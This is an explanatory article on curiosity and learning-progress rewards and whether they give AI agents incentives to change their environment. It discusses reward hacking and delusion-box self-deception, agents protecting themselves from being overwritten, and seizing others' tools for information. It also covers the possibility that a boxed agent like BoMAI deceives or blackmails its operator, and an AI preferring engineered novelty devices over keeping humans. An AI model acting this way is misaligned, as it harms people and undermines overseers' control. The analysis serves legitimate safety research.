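# Do curiosity and learning-progress rewards give AI agents reasons to change their environment?

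## What curiosity rewards are and how an agent can raise them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the standard mathematics.

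In most applications, a designer writes a reward for one task, such as the score in a video game or the distance between a robot's hand and a cup. This is called an extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward depends instead on the agent's own learning, predictions or control over its surroundings, whatever the outside task. Researchers often call intrinsic rewards curiosity rewards, though the label covers several quite different formulas. An agent that earns reward by learning may be able to earn more by changing what there is to learn, a possibility that mostly doesn't arise with a game score.

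Designers add intrinsic rewards mainly because extrinsic ones can be very rare. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player moves between rooms and scores only by picking up an object or reaching an exit. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never does either, so it has almost no reward to learn from. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained agents in a nine-room maze from the game Doom where the only extrinsic reward was for finding a vest, about 350 steps from the farthest room even by the best route. A reward for reaching unfamiliar places gives the agent feedback to learn from before it finds an extrinsic reward.

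A more ambitious reason is that an agent may also have no set list of tasks. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, point out that people grow up without one, and that an agent in the same position has to work out for itself what to learn. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, add that a robot that learns throughout its life should be able to do thousands of tasks, and nobody will write a separate reward function for each.

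The usual way to combine intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, according to Aubret and colleagues, is a weighted sum, r = α·r_int + β·r_ext. Setting β to zero leaves an agent driven by curiosity alone. They also point out that an extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment, so the same feat earns the same score every time, while an intrinsic reward depends on what the agent has already experienced, so the same event may earn nothing the second time.

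### The main formulas

Murphy sorts intrinsic rewards into those that concern knowledge and those that concern competence. Knowledge-based rewards usually need a predictor, a part of the agent that learns to forecast observations. Write q(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the predictor gives to the next observation s′ when the agent takes action a in situation s. The simplest reward of this sort is prediction error, or surprise:

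r = −log₂ q(s′ | s, a)

With base-2 logarithms, the reward is measured in bits. An event the predictor gave probability 1 earns 0 bits, one given probability 1/2 earns 1 bit, and one given probability 1/256 earns 8 bits. A robot gets a lot of reward when it first nudges an unfamiliar ball and sees it roll off sideways, but little after fifty nudges. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, Schmidhuber recalls that his first curious agents, in 1990, used prediction error as their reward. Pathak and colleagues use a variant for camera images, r = (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ(s′) is a short numerical summary of the image, φ̂(s′) is the predictor's forecast of that summary, and η sets the scale.

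Visit-count novelty gives the agent a reward of r = 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times it has visited situation s, and needs no predictor. The fourth visit to a room therefore earns half the reward of the first. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so Murphy describes substitutes for the count. In random network distillation, for instance, one network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second, frozen network. The reward is the first network's error, which is small on images similar to those it has trained on.

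Information gain measures how far an observation moves the predictor's forecast:

r = D_KL(q_after ‖ q_before)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures, in bits, how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the predictor is given that a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds. The first flip shifts its forecast from 50:50 to certainty, a gain of 1 bit, and later flips add no reward. Schmidhuber dates his version of this reward to 1995.

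Learning progress is the formula that matters most for the question of environment shaping. It pays for improvement in the predictor:

r = L(old predictor, data) − L(new predictor, data)

L is the loss, which can be a total error or the number of bits needed to record the data with the predictor's help. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement, after noticing that his 1990 agents had a reason to stay wherever errors remained high. In his later general version, the data are the agent's whole history so far, and he insists that the old and new predictors be tested on the same data. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) expresses the same reward as the number of bits saved. For example, an agent makes progress if it records a song, discovers the refrain and can then store the recording in less space.

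Errors need to be compared on the same data because otherwise a robot can collect reward without learning anything. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that compares its current error with its error a little while ago. When it moves from a hard activity to an easy one, its error drops, and it sometimes gets more reward than real improvement would bring. It ends up switching between activities because switching itself earns reward. To prevent this, they divide the robot's experience into regions of similar situations and keep an error record for each. The reward is then the fall in average error within one region, typically between two smoothed averages about 15 trials apart. With this reward, a physical robot on a baby's play mat first took up activities that were easy to learn and later moved on to harder ones.

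Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They were presumably referring to deep networks that learn from images, since Oudeyer and colleagues had measured a form of learning progress on a robot ten years earlier. This difficulty probably helps explain why so many deep-learning agents have used prediction error despite its known flaw.

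Competence progress applies the same idea to skill. Its simplest form is r = P_new(g) − P_old(g), the rise in the agent's estimated chance of reaching a goal g. A robot whose estimated chance of grasping a cup rises from 20 to 60 per cent gets a reward of 0.4, and it gets nothing for goals that it always reaches or never reaches. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, a study of human adults, describes models in which motivation is high while the probability of success is rising, and a variant in which motivation is high whenever that probability is low. The two can differ greatly, since an impossible goal scores zero for progress and the maximum for difficulty.

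Empowerment is about control, and learning does not enter into it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define it for a single step as

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the action A and the next observation S′, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over every possible way of choosing actions. A robot in an open field with four moves that lead to four distinguishable squares has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. In a corner, where two of the moves leave it standing still, only three outcomes remain and it has about 1.6 bits. At the bottom of a pit, where every move leaves it in place, it has zero. Because of the maximum, empowerment depends on what the agent could do, so an agent can raise it by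 moving to a place with more options even if it never uses them.

Surprise minimisation reverses the sign of prediction error:

r = log₂ q(s′ | s, a)

The reward is never above zero and reaches zero when everything goes as forecast. Friston and colleagues have proposed a more elaborate theory along these lines, in which an agent reduces its prediction errors both by correcting its forecasts and by acting on the world until the signals match them. Changing the environment is therefore part of the theory. The standard objection is that such an agent should go to a dark room and stay there. Schmidhuber contrasts this with a progress reward, which drops to zero once the dark room is predictable and so gives the agent a reason to leave.

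### Ignorance and noise

Some surprise comes from ignorance and some from chance, and the difference decides how most of these rewards behave in the long run. Let p be the true distribution of the next observation and q the predictor's forecast. The average surprise splits exactly into two parts:

average of −log₂ q = H(p) + D_KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy of the true distribution, is noise that no amount of data removes, called irreducible or aleatoric uncertainty. D_KL(p ‖ q) is the extra expected loss from a wrong forecast. This reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty goes to zero as the predictor learns.

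A predictor that starts out expecting a fair coin to land heads 90 per cent of the time has an average surprise of about 1.74 bits per flip. The coin's randomness accounts for 1 bit and the predictor's mistake for the other 0.74. After enough flips the mistake disappears, but the 1 bit remains, so an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps getting rewarded for watching the coin. This is why researchers worry that such agents will settle in front of a television showing static, a case that later experiments have tested. Pathak and colleagues give the milder example of leaves in a breeze. They train the image summary φ to keep only what helps identify the agent's own actions, so that the leaves don't count towards the prediction error.

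Whether something is noise or just not yet learned depends on the learner. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine an error-seeking robot that keeps running fast into a wall because it cannot predict the bounce. The bounce is fully determined by classical mechanics, but the robot would need precise knowledge of its own body and the wall to calculate it. Schmidhuber gives the example of the decimal expansion of π, which looks random to any simple statistical learner even though a very short program can print it. A better predictor can therefore learn from data that a weaker one treats as noise.

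Empowerment handles noise differently. Schmidhuber suggests that it might favour random inputs, but the formula gives little support for this when the randomness is outside the agent's control. A coin flip that the agent cannot influence adds 1 bit to the uncertainty about the next observation and 1 bit to the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, so the two cancel.

Learning progress removes the pull of noise, and it has another property that is easy to miss. Suppose the agent keeps to one fixed source and the predictor's average loss on it goes from L₀ to L₁ to L₂ and so on. The rewards add up to

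(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (Lₙ₋₁ − Lₙ) = L₀ − Lₙ

The loss cannot stay below the irreducible noise, so the total reward cannot exceed the reducible part of the initial loss. Each fixed source can therefore provide only a finite amount of reward. Once an agent has used up one source, it has to find or make another to keep earning reward.

### Four sources, counted in bits

Prediction error is the agent's surprise at each thing it sees or hears. To measure learning progress, we let the predictor learn from one play, then compare how many bits the old and new versions of the predictor need to encode the next play.

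A fixed picture gives no reward of either kind after the first look, because the predictor has already learned it. With a fair coin, the predictor's error stays at 1 bit per flip however long it studies the coin, so a prediction-error agent receives 1 bit of reward per flip indefinitely and a learning-progress agent receives none. An unknown pattern of 8 zeros and ones has 256 equally likely forms, so the predictor's error is 8 bits the first time the pattern plays and zero once the predictor has memorised it. A learning-progress agent therefore receives 8 bits of reward in total, however often the pattern repeats. If the agent learns slowly, the reward may be spread over many plays, but the total is the same.

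Suppose we add a machine with a button. Each press draws a new 8-bit pattern at random and plays it twice. The learning-progress agent learns the pattern from the first play and is tested on the second, so it earns 8 bits each time it presses the button.

| Source | Prediction error | Learning progress | Surprise minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed picture, after the first look | 0 | 0 | 0, the maximum |
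| Fair coin | 1 bit per flip, without end | 0 | −1 bit per flip |
| One unknown 8-bit pattern, replayed | 8 bits, once | 8 bits in all | −8 bits, once |
| Button that draws a new 8-bit pattern and plays it twice | 8 bits per press, without end | 8 bits per press, without end | −8 bits per press |

Over sixteen symbols, the prediction-error agent gets 16 bits of reward from the coin and 8 from the button machine. The learning-progress agent gets nothing from the coin and 8 bits from the machine. The surprise minimiser does best with the picture, and loses reward if anyone presses the button. Rewarding learning progress therefore removes the incentive to seek noise, but an agent still has an incentive to seek a renewable supply of easy things to learn.

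Whether the machine can supply reward endlessly depends on how the designer measures progress. A powerful enough predictor could learn the machine's one real rule, that everything comes twice, and then copy the first play to forecast the second. Schmidhuber's ideal formula compares the old and new predictors over the whole history, so once both contain that rule, the difference is zero and the machine yields no more reward. He acknowledges, though, that practical systems have looked at only parts of the history, for efficiency, and a predictor that has to store each pattern afresh would keep generating reward. To keep rewarding the ideal learner, the machine would have to supply new kinds of regularity, not only new instances of one kind. Such a machine is much harder to build, although a good laboratory may come fairly close.

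Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, describe a more everyday case. A reader finishes a novel and has no wish to read it again, but goes straight back to the bookshop. The shop has become more valuable because the reader has learned that it can supply another novel. It has the same role as the button machine, and as the secret-revealing machines in a thought experiment about very capable agents. An agent that values a source in this way would be worse off if the source closed and better off if it grew.

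### Ways to raise the reward

Environment shaping means changing the surroundings, other agents or the supply of tasks to raise later reward. It is one of several kinds of strategy open to an agent, and these strategies differ a lot in how much disruption they cause.

- Go where the reward already is. Schmidhuber describes a world with red boxes, each of which holds a new and easy pattern, and blue boxes full of static. The agent only has to learn to open the next red box. This is ordinary exploration, and it ends when the red boxes run out.
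- Protect the source. An agent that profits from the button machine loses by its removal, and loses everything if someone switches the agent itself off. Schmidhuber notes that his objective adds up reward over the agent's remaining life and so takes in the possibility of extending that life.
- Make more of it. The agent could build a second machine, or refill the red boxes. Schmidhuber's definitions speak throughout of finding or creating data, and the reward makes no distinction between the two.
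- Simplify or complicate the world. The direction depends on the formula. A surprise minimiser gains from quiet and a prediction-error agent from disorder, while empowerment rises when obstacles disappear or a new staircase opens up another floor.
- Influence other agents. An opponent who keeps changing tactics is a source of surprise, a helper who brings new toys is a source of lessons, and a neighbour who reliably does as told is a source of control.
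- Choose the tasks. According to Murphy, designers often look for goals that are neither too easy nor too hard, because learning progress is greatest there. An agent that sets its own goals, or another agent's, can steer towards that middle band, as language models do when they earn reward for proposing tasks.
- Alter its own learner. Schmidhuber discusses a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected reward, and he allows that reward to be curiosity reward.

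The last option could also include forgetting something in order to relearn it. With the signed formula, this yields no net reward, because forgetting a lesson subtracts exactly as much reward as relearning it adds. But if a designer discards negative progress, or takes its absolute value as Schmidhuber did in one of his 1991 systems, the agent could in principle gain reward by forgetting and relearning the same thing.

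Designers add curiosity rewards to get agents to seek out chances to learn, so some of this behavior is intended. A robot that stacks blocks to learn how towers fall is doing roughly what they hoped for. Some of the other options are reward hacking, the usual term for getting a high reward in a way the designer did not want. The reward formula does not distinguish intended behavior from reward hacking, because it depends only on the change in the predictor, the count or the capacity for control.

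### Incentive, learned behaviour and observed behaviour

A reward gives an agent an incentive to change its environment if some available course of action that includes the change would earn more reward than any course without it. The worked example shows that such an incentive exists for the button machine, given the measure of progress used there. The incentive is a property of the reward, so whether any particular agent ever presses the button is a separate question. Schmidhuber makes a similar distinction between the goal, which is data that the predictor can learn from, and the means, which he leaves to the learning algorithm.

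Training may fail to discover the actions that would raise the reward. If the button is at the far end of a ten-step corridor with nothing to learn on the way, the agent has to walk the corridor by chance at least once, and the algorithm then has to credit the reward to earlier steps that earned none at the time. The robot in Oudeyer and colleagues' experiments could not do this even in principle, because it maximises only the progress it expects at the very next step, and each step down the corridor scores zero. Oudeyer and colleagues first define the objective as a discounted sum of future progress, which can make the corridor well worth walking, but they simplified it for the experiments to study the progress measure without the complications of delayed reward. Schmidhuber criticises the design because a small immediate reward will always outweigh any number of large later ones. If a robot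 of this kind leaves its surroundings alone, that is therefore weak evidence about what the reward would favour in an agent that plans further ahead.

A changed environment also does not by itself show that the reward drove the change, because a robot that explores will knock things over whatever its reward. Better evidence comes from comparing agents that differ only in their reward, or from an agent that keeps making a change that predictably raises its reward. Salge and colleagues observed simulated agents restructuring a world of blocks in ways that fit the agents' own bodies. But those agents calculate empowerment directly and choose their actions from the result, so the experiments don't show whether agents trained by trial and error would learn to do the same.

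## Formal models of agents that seek predictions or knowledge

A robot may ignore a button that would increase its reward simply because it cannot plan that far ahead. Theorists avoid this problem by studying agents with unlimited computing power, which overlook no plan that their beliefs support. Such an agent's behavior depends only on its utility function and its beliefs, so the method is good at finding incentives but much worse at predicting what a trained network will do.

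Most of this work starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter set out in a 2005 book. AIXI treats every computer program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis about the world. A program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The agent drops any program that an observation contradicts. To choose an action, it considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations, calculates the expected utility of each plan under the remaining programs, and takes the first action of the best plan. Utility here is a number assigned to a history of actions and observations, and reward is one special case.

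No computer can carry this out. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, accept this limitation because only an incomputable agent can be guaranteed to find the best strategy. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) raises a doubt that applies to much of the theory of intrinsic motivation. The theory usually puts no limits on the agent relative to its environment, so it may not suit an agent in a world much bigger than itself, as every trained network is.

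### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked what an ideal agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. They imagine a device called the delusion box between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action for the world and a program for the box. The box applies the program to whatever the world sends back, and the agent sees only the result. Initially the program passes everything through unchanged. The box stands for any way an agent could alter its own observations, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its rewards.

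They compare four agents with the same machinery for learning and planning. Only the utility and the weighting of future steps differ.

| Agent | Utility | Weight on future steps | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | Equal, up to a fixed horizon | Show a reward of 1 for ever |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations show the goal reached, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step | Show the shortest evidence of success |
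| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each correct forecast of the next observation, otherwise 0 | Equal, up to a fixed horizon | Show something trivially predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that fit the history h | All on one step, a fixed distance ahead | No consistent use |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box has an expected value of at least P. Refusing has an expected value of at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), since the reward cannot exceed 1 even if the box does not exist. Using the box is therefore better once P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds if r̄ is 0.5. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be that confident.

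The goal-seeking agent chooses the box at a lower P, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If faking evidence of success takes 3 steps and real success takes 10, the box is the better choice once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1/128.

The prediction-seeking agent is similar to the surprise minimiser. In a complicated world, it makes many wrong forecasts before it learns the rules. It makes fewer errors learning that there is a box that can replace its observations than learning everything behind the box. Once it puts more than half its weight on worlds with a box, it can set the box to output only zeros, forecast zeros, and earn reward at every step. This is a very simple case of environment shaping, in which the agent changes only its own input. The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and still see everything else, but the prediction-seeking agent has to replace its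 observations, so it can no longer see the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent does best when ρ(h) is small, so it gains by ruling out programs. If it tells the box to print zeros, every program that includes such a box predicts zeros, whatever it implies about the world behind the box, so seeing zeros rules out none of these programs. Looking at the world does rule some of them out. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not consistently use the box, though it may still try it a few times to find out how it works.

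Orseau explained the intuition in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), saying that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment" because the agent already knows whatever it would put there. This argument depends heavily on unlimited computation, which lets an ideal agent work out what its own program will print. A neural network could send the box a program for the digits of π and mispredict almost every digit, so a network with a surprise reward could still gain reward by deceiving itself.

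Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, observes that the arguments about the first three agents look formal but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau are fairly open about this, and call their results "statements" and "arguments". Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent has a further gap, because it concerns a version that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and they simply expect the learning version to behave similarly.

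In the second half of their paper, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. The box already gives the reinforcement-learning agent perfect reward, so the only remaining threat to that reward is having its code overwritten. Under some simplifying conditions, its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent built purely to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent, which resists the box, doesn't reduce to a survival agent, because staying intact earns it nothing unless it also learns. But it still has an incentive to protect itself, because it can no longer choose informative actions if the environment modifies it.

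An agent with access to its own code might also replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of the change and judges the future by its current utility function. A knowledge-seeking agent that plans this way would reject an easier goal because its later self would stop learning. The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs and utilities do not themselves depend on the modifications. It cannot show that a trained network evaluates the future this way, or by any stable utility function.

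### From improbable histories to information gain

In a deterministic world, an observation that the agent thought improbable always rules out some hypothesis, so −ρ(h) is a reasonable measure of knowledge. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proved that for a class of horizons, the behaviour of an agent that maximises this measure eventually becomes optimal, with no teacher to supply rewards. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) restricts the guarantee to deterministic computable worlds and includes a warning that noise distracts the agent in all other worlds.

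Like an agent rewarded for prediction error, this agent gains from watching a fair coin, because every flip halves the probability of its history, even if it already knows the coin is fair. In the MIRI interview, Orseau said that his first agent might stare at a television showing static forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion. Such an agent would also have a reason to build a source of noise if it could not find one.

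Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced the utility with expected information gain. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write the gain from an observation e as

IG(e) = H(beliefs before e) − H(beliefs after e)

where H is entropy and the beliefs are the weights on the competing hypotheses. The formula therefore measures uncertainty about which world the agent is in, and not uncertainty about what it will see next.

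Suppose an agent can either watch a television that it knows shows only random static or open a closed door that has either a corridor or a brick wall behind it. An agent that scores observations by their improbability watches the television, while one that scores them by information gain opens the door.

Orseau and colleagues show that their agent does not count noise as information, learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes, and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. In the interview, Orseau explained that an agent that aimed to predict the future perfectly could jump into a pit where it sees the same thing whatever it does. The jump has no value under information gain, because there is nothing to learn in the pit. The results hold for any countable set of hypotheses, including all computable worlds that involve chance.

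Aslanides and colleagues tested approximations of these agents in small simulated mazes, typically ten squares by ten, where one tile gave a reward at random with a probability of 75 per cent. In one version, the agents were uncertain only about where that tile was. The two agents that value improbable observations found it and stayed there, because its rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. The information-gain agent had nothing more to learn and moved at random. In another version, the agents were also uncertain about the maze's layout, and the information-gain agent explored considerably more than the others. In one illustrated run, it left the reward tile and had discovered over 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

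These agents kept explicit probabilities over maze layouts and planned six steps ahead. A deep network has no explicit set of hypotheses, so its designers have to approximate information gain, and the approximation may well respond to noise again. The agents could only walk or stand still, so the tests could not show whether they would change their environment.

### What information gain leaves open

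The total information an agent can expect to gain over its lifetime cannot exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs, provided that entropy is finite. For example, an agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses has 10 bits of uncertainty, so it can expect to gain at most 10 bits, whatever it builds. Even the button machine cannot provide endless reward, so an ideal information-gain agent has no incentive to manufacture novelty forever.

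The agent may still have an incentive to get at the information that exists. Suppose it can learn 6 of its 10 bits by looking around, but needs someone else's telescope to learn the other 4. Taking the telescope raises the expected total from 6 to 10 bits, and the utility function has no term for the owner. The same applies to destructive tests, such as loading a bridge until it collapses to find out how strong it is. The loss of the bridge matters to the agent only if it could have learned more from it. The result about traps gives little reassurance here, because the agent avoids situations where its learning stops, and a disaster for everyone else could be very informative.

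This argument is informal, and the closest formal result concerns the reverse relation, how information affects an agent's options. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that free information never shrinks the set of gambles open to an agent, which makes information useful for almost any goal. The same reasoning in reverse shows only that extra options never lower the best information gain an agent can expect, provided it gives up nothing to get them. The options may not raise that gain either, and the condition fails for seizing a telescope, which takes time and invites resistance.

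*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the argument that agents with very different goals will all seek power. Many versions of that argument show at most that power would help agents achieve their goals, and then assume that agents will pursue it. The same objection applies to arguments about knowledge-seeking agents. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes an agent whose objective includes a bonus for control itself, which leads directly to power-seeking. An information-gain objective has no such bonus, so a knowledge-seeking agent would want a tool such as a telescope only for the information it provides.

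### Thorough exploration in a world with traps

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption. They consider asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected future reward in every computable world eventually approaches the best available from their current situation. They prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself.

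The proof relies on the agent never being able to rule out an untested possibility. Suppose it has jumped off a roof three times and never does so again. There is a computable world that matches all its experience but in which a fourth jump would bring maximum reward for ever. An agent that refuses the fourth jump does badly in that world, and so lacks the guarantee. An agent with the guarantee must therefore try every computable course of action again and again, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt at something dangerous carries at least a 1 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent, and it approaches zero as the number of attempts grows without limit.

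The theorem assumes that the true world offers no way to secure near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. They also prove a slightly weaker version of the theorem for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

An agent that measures information gain can still fall under the theorem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, and which follows a knowledge-seeking policy while exploring. The theorem applies to Inq because Inq satisfies the strong guarantee. It does not cover a pure knowledge-seeker, which has no outside reward to optimise. A pure knowledge-seeker's reluctance to enter traps is presumably compatible with the theorem's result for Inq, because an agent can avoid traps it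 recognises and still fall into an unfamiliar one while exploring.

The theorem applies to any event that the agent's history of actions and observations could reveal, not only to destruction. A flooded valley would qualify if the agent could see the valley. If the agent keeps getting recognisable chances to cause the flood, the flood happens, even if it doesn't raise the reward. Exploration can therefore change the world permanently without any incentive to change it.

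No one has shown that a trained network has this guarantee, and the theorem doesn't apply to a network that stops exploring. AIXI itself can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another either never gives a reward or gives 1 at every use from some unknown step onwards. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that the second action will never give a reward. Another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries again. The theorem also sets no timescale, so "eventually" could be long after the system has been switched off.

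### Letting a human explore

One way to reduce the danger of thorough exploration is to have someone else do it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. The rest of the time, it maximises reward according to its current beliefs. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help become vanishingly rare. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that its initial uncertainty is finite.

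Mentee was tested in a ten-by-ten grid where an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every later step. It outperformed Inq, two other thorough explorers and its own mentor, which knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that the exploration is as safe as the mentor. The agent could still enter a trap while pursuing reward if its beliefs were mistaken.

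*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a human mentor with a physical barrier. Its agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in observations and rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI maximises reward for the current episode only. Those rewards are fixed before its actions can affect the outside world, so gaining power outside the room cannot increase them.

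At the start of each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it would expect to learn if the human mentor chose the actions. The probability that the mentor takes over is

p = min{1, η·IG}

where IG is the expected information gain and η is a constant that the designer sets. Information gain plays no part in how BoMAI picks its own actions. It therefore has no incentive to make the world more informative, or to seize a telescope, however curious the formula may look. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, the sum of p² over all episodes has a finite expected value, and the mentor's work dwindles.

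Even in a sealed room, BoMAI might come to believe that its true reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell, and that someone outside could later tamper with the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with it, this belief fits all of BoMAI's experience, and it would give BoMAI a reason to influence the operator. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues penalise hypotheses that need more memory to compute what happens during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis with this flaw needs more memory than the true hypothesis, because it has to track the outside world as well as the room. Under that assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as the penalty grows more severe.

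For the period before that, they have only informal reasons for optimism. They expect BoMAI to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They also concede that it might deceive the operator with a convincing but wrong answer, or try blackmail. The proof is even harder to apply to a trained network. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, doesn't provide an explicit list of hypotheses to which a designer could apply the memory penalty. It also doesn't guarantee that the network can represent the true hypothesis.

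## Thought experiments about a very capable curious AI

Unlimited computing power makes an agent easier to reason about, but no real system has it. The thought experiments in this section are about an AI that is far more capable than people but still has limited memory and time. Their aim is to work out which of its possible plans would earn the most reward. Several of these thought experiments are responses to suggestions by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Elon Musk that curiosity would lead an AI to value humanity.

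### Compression progress as a goal

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (Schmidhuber, 2007) proposes that an intelligent agent should keep every observation it makes and look for ever shorter programs that reproduce the record. The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves, and Schmidhuber thinks this compression progress accounts for a good deal of human culture. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he describes the history of science as a history of compression progress. Kepler's data on the planets took up much less space once he knew that planets follow ellipses, and the law of gravity later covered falling stones as well. Art fits the theory because regular things also take less space. Half of a symmetrical face is enough to reconstruct the whole.

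Schmidhuber gave a talk on this idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, he proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that he expected AI to be fascinated by humans and protective of them by default. Both accounts come from critics, and his actual position may well have been more qualified.

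Musk made a similar argument in 2023 about his new company, xAI. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Musk's plan for a "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" AI. Musk thought such an AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming in a moral code, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

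Both arguments rely on people being worth studying. But an AI with this motive would compare people with the best source of reward it could make from the same resources, so being more interesting than Mars would not be enough reason for it to keep them.

### The seed-revealing device

Yudkowsky raised this problem in the question period after Schmidhuber's talk. In *AI Alignment*, a 2016 MIRI talk, he recalls saying that the AI would do best to build something that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The supplement to his book with Soares gives a version with a pseudo-random generator, a program that expands a short number (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random. None of these accounts includes Schmidhuber's answer.

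Suppose a device picks a 256-bit seed at random, hides it, and uses it to generate and print a million bits. The AI records the stream but finds no pattern in it. Trying every seed could take 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) attempts, so if the generator is good, the AI has no practical way to work out the seed. Then the device prints the seed. The AI runs the generator, sees that the output matches the stream, and deletes its copy of the stream, which it can now regenerate. If the generator's program takes up 10,000 bits, the program and seed together take up 10,256 bits, compared with a million for the stream.

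| Moment | What the AI has to store | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The stream has finished | The whole stream | 1,000,000 |
| The seed has just appeared | The stream and the seed | 1,000,256 |
| The AI has used the seed | The generator's program and the seed | 10,256 |
| The same point with a later device | The new seed only | 256 more |

The first device saves 990,000 bits. Each later one saves the full million, because the AI already has the generator's program. The device has to choose the seed itself and keep it secret, since an AI that knew the seed in advance could compress the stream as it arrived.

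An AI can never save more bits than it recorded. A device that lets it save over 99.9 per cent of them is therefore close to the best possible source of savings for a given amount of observation. Scientific data usually offers less, because much of it is noise and the patterns can take years to find. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that devices could supply simple explanations thousands or millions of times faster than conversations with living people. The exact factor is a guess, but the limit on savings makes it fairly clear that devices would be faster.

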